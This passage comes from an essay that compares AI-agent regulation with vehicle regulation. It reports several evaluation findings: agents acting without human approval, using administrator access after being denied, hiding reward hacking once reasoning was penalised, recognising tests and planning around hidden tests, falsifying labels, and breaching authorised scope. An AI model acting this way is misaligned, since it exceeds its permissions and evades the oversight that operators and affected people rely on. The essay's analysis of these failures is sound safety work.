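Speed limits also protect human oversight. If a person must approve every payment and the agent proposes 30 a minute, the person has two seconds for each. A reviewer who needs 20 seconds to compare a payment with its invoice can handle three a minute, so a sensible rule would cap proposals at that rate. Regulation No. 157 requires a car to keep driving safely while its driver takes over, but a payment is easier to handle because it can wait for approval.

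However, the approval must come from a person. In the UK institute's exercises, GPT-6 Astra tried to ask the user for permission in 81 percent of cases, but in 27 percent it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Software outside the model should hold the action until someone with the authority to approve it does.

Vehicle rules also specify what a system does when it can't continue, and agents need a similar fallback. Stopping is usually safe for an agent that pays bills, but it can do harm in other tasks, as it can when a car stops in the fast lane. An agent that stops halfway through reorganizing a shop's database may leave the shop unable to use it. A rule could require operators to restore the last working version within a set number of minutes, and inspectors could time how long that takes.

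Researchers have begun to compare vehicles and agents directly, mostly by level of autonomy. Their scales for agents resemble the one for cars, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5. *Relational Archetypes* (Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet, 2026) instead compares how each kind of machine relates to the people around it. It lists six relationships, from passive (an agent that filters notifications in the background) to confrontational (one that deletes online comments against their writers' wishes).

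Lorente and colleagues also note that designers make automated cars drive defensively because the cars can't fully understand human surroundings. They suggest that a closer comparison could help define design goals for agents, but they don't propose numeric limits. For the company's agent, a defensive rule might require approval for the first payment to any new supplier.

Boddy and Joseph liken mandatory tests of an agent's independence and persistence to crash tests, and a legal ceiling on these traits to emission standards. The comparison supports testing better than it supports a ceiling. Decades of injury research connect the forces measured on a crash-test dummy to broken bones, but nobody has yet connected a persistence score to lost money or leaked records.

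### The case against

The most important objection is that many serious harms can't be measured in units, as the leaked document shows. A law that capped payments but did not cover email could also make an agent appear safer than it is. NHTSA worried in 2020 that a premature standard for automated cars would create the same false sense of security.

Nearly everyone on the road wants to avoid a collision, but agents often work for one person in ways that affect others. Lorente and colleagues point out that a single machine can have several relationships at once. A robotaxi helps its passenger and competes with a taxi driver. An agent that negotiates prices for the shop may save its owner money at a supplier's expense. Anyone who wants to limit the harm such an agent does must first decide whose losses count.

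An agent may also find a way around a limit, whereas a car's planning software doesn't look for a route on which the following-distance limit no longer applies. In another example from OpenAI's simulated tasks, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to add fake users to a workspace for testing. The model was denied access through the normal method, so it used an administrator's connection to write the memberships directly into the database. Even a limit that worked perfectly on the normal method would not have prevented this. Operators must therefore restrict every route to an action, which is harder in a large computer system than on a motorway.

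A payment cap is useful whether or not email can be measured in units, so the case for one survives these objections. But they do limit what an authority can conclude from a set of such caps. It could confirm that an agent can't lose more than $5,000 a day without knowing whether the agent gives customers honest answers.

### Gaming: good limits, wrong incentives

Even a measure with clear units and repeatable tests can fail once someone has a reason to beat it. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example from vehicle regulation. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognized the official laboratory test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The emission controls worked fully during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of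 nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The limit was sound, because nitrogen oxides damage the lungs and laboratories can measure them accurately. The weakness was that regulators tested cars only under conditions the cars' software could detect. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The EU later added a road test to the laboratory test, which made it much less useful to lower emissions only in the laboratory.

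AI training can accidentally produce behavior similar to the deliberate cheating by Volkswagen's engineers. Developers train models partly by rewarding solutions that score well. A model may then learn *reward hacking*, or earning the reward through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Developers look for such shortcuts by reading the reasoning that models write out as they work.

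Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, examines a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was applying to the written reasoning as well. The run wasn't part of any released model. These were the changes over the course of training:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
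| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If shortcuts increased by 26 percent, as the signs of them did, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. A regulator who had capped hacking-related language would have recorded a large improvement while the behavior got worse.

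In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, although the run was small and another model might respond differently.

The best remedy is to pair each measure with another that doesn't improve when the system hides something. Google's researchers found the problem because they examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. For the company's agent, an operator could count the payments that monitoring software flags and also audit a random sample of the rest. If the agent learned to avoid flags, auditors would start to find errors. The sample must be fairly large because, by the 3/*n* rule, 300 payments without an error show only that the error rate is probably below 1 percent.

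Developers must also keep the second measure out of training. If they rewarded the model for clean audits, it could learn to make payments that look correct to an auditor.

### Agents that recognize a test

Volkswagen's software needed clues from the steering wheel. A language model can read its instructions, notice that a company name looks invented and conclude that it is in a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI models for deception, counted how often models mentioned this in their reasoning:

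| Setting | Share of runs that mentioned a test |
|---|---|
| Real internal tasks, several models | 0.76% |
| Replays of those tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replays of those tasks, GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's scenarios, GPT-5.5, very high effort | 27.7% |
| Apollo's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra, very high effort | 41.1% |
| Apollo's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 50.6% |

The figures count only awareness that the models put into words, and they seem to be rising from one model to the next. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and expects future versions to be aware all the time unless OpenAI changes course. That is an extrapolation from a few releases, but a regulator planning a rule for the next ten years can't ignore it.

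In one of Apollo's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of more than 99 percent. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because rates of test awareness were high and the testing period was short.

Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily make a model behave better. When OpenAI compared two models on the replayed tasks, GPT-6 Astra had 53 percent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57 percent after OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, so stated awareness of testing doesn't explain the improvement. Recognizing a test can even make a model look worse. The UK institute notes that GPT-6 Astra may have attacked outside targets partly because it had correctly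 inferred that they were simulated.

Hidden tests are the traditional way to prevent gaming, and they keep developers from tuning a model to known questions. They work less well when the model expects them. In examples OpenAI published, a model given an impossible coding task reasoned about whether hidden tests might run after it submitted its answer and whether they would catch what it planned to do.

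Data from real use are a better remedy. OpenAI replayed past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, by keeping each conversation up to a certain point and letting the new model continue. Another model simulated the software tools. A judge then compared each replay with the original and picked the replay as the real one in 42.6 percent of pairs, where 50 percent would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. With this method, a developer can test a model on realistic work before release without risking anyone's files.

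Testing before release can't replace observation afterward, because new users bring new tasks. OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra's tool use after release, but the model's system card reports that its written reasoning reveals misbehavior less often than that of earlier models. Boddy and Joseph argue that probes of a model's internal state would be harder to deceive than checks on its outputs, but this is untested. For actions such as payments and file deletions, logs of what the agent did are the most reliable data available after release, because they don't depend on the agent's written account of its reasons.

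### Averages that hide unreliability

A system can also pass a test without cheating and still be unreliable. Suppose two agents each complete 97 percent of the tasks in a test. One always fails the same 3 percent of tasks. The other has an independent 3 percent chance of failing each time it tries any task. If an agent had to succeed five times in a row to get credit for a task, the first agent would still score 97 percent, but the second would score only about 86 percent.

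An operator can keep an agent away from tasks it always fails at, much as Regulation No. 157 keeps automated driving off city streets. Occasional failures on tasks the agent usually does well are harder to exclude.

Small error rates add up quickly for agents because agents take many steps. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and each has a 99 percent chance of success, the agent completes the task about 60 percent of the time. An agent that makes 30 payments a minute and gets 99.9 percent of them right makes almost two mistakes an hour.

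The same applies to attacks. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of prompt injections hidden in outside content, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor. Even with this large improvement, if the company's agent faced 1,000 such attacks in a day, about two would succeed, and attackers could reuse the ones that worked.

A perfect score applies only to the situations in the test. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes an evaluation of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the UK institute tested much the same kind of restraint in its exercises and found violations in 12 percent of runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet. OpenAI has since added a warning to its system card that observing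 no failures doesn't establish reliability in every setting.

Regulators can respond by setting a minimum for consistency instead of an average. The US braking standard already does this by requiring cars to avoid contact at every speed in a range. For an agent, a test could run each task 20 times with different wording and count the task as passed only if all 20 runs succeed. Separate minimums for each kind of task would also prevent good results on easy tasks from hiding bad ones on dangerous tasks. But carmakers' trouble with the braking standard suggests that such a rule would be expensive to meet, so it makes most sense for irreversible actions.

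### Value judgments inside parameters

Choosing a number can also settle a dispute about values without anyone noticing. The parameters of RSS determine how much bad driving a careful driver must expect, and its inventors presented them as a choice for regulators. Similar choices in software for AI agents can look like technical settings.

RiskGate, the monitoring software that Marín and Chaudhary propose, adjusts its own limits by trial and error, with a score of −2 for a false positive and −1 for a false negative. If these terms have their usual meaning, blocking a harmless action counts as twice as bad as allowing a harmful one.

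Suppose *p* is the probability that an action is harmful. Blocking it has an expected loss of 2 × (1 − *p*), and allowing it has an expected loss of *p*. The two are equal when *p* is two thirds, so software that minimized expected loss would allow an action with a 60 percent chance of harm. With the weights reversed, it would block any action whose probability of harm is above one third.

Marín and Chaudhary call their design conservative and say they prefer false positives to safety violations. On the usual reading of the terms, the reversed weights would fit that aim better. Few people who read only the description would suspect that the weights might contradict it.

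No single pair of weights suits every action. A shop might reasonably allow a $5 refund that has a 60 percent chance of being a mistake, but its owner would hardly accept those odds for deleting the customer database. The weights also affect who bears the harm from errors. False alarms mostly inconvenience the company that runs the agent, while a missed leak may hurt customers most.

Publishing the weights would help only if the operator also explained what they mean in practice, for example that the software blocks any action that is more likely than not to cause harm. Someone accountable to the people at risk should then approve the weights. The EU's rule for driverless shuttles comes close to this, because anyone who reads its braking rates can see when standing passengers must bear the risk of a fall.

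The exposure formula also requires a value judgment about how much loss the operator may risk. A $5,000 limit might be trivial for a large retailer but ruinous for a customer whose bank account the agent can use. A rule that sets such a limit should therefore specify whose money it protects.
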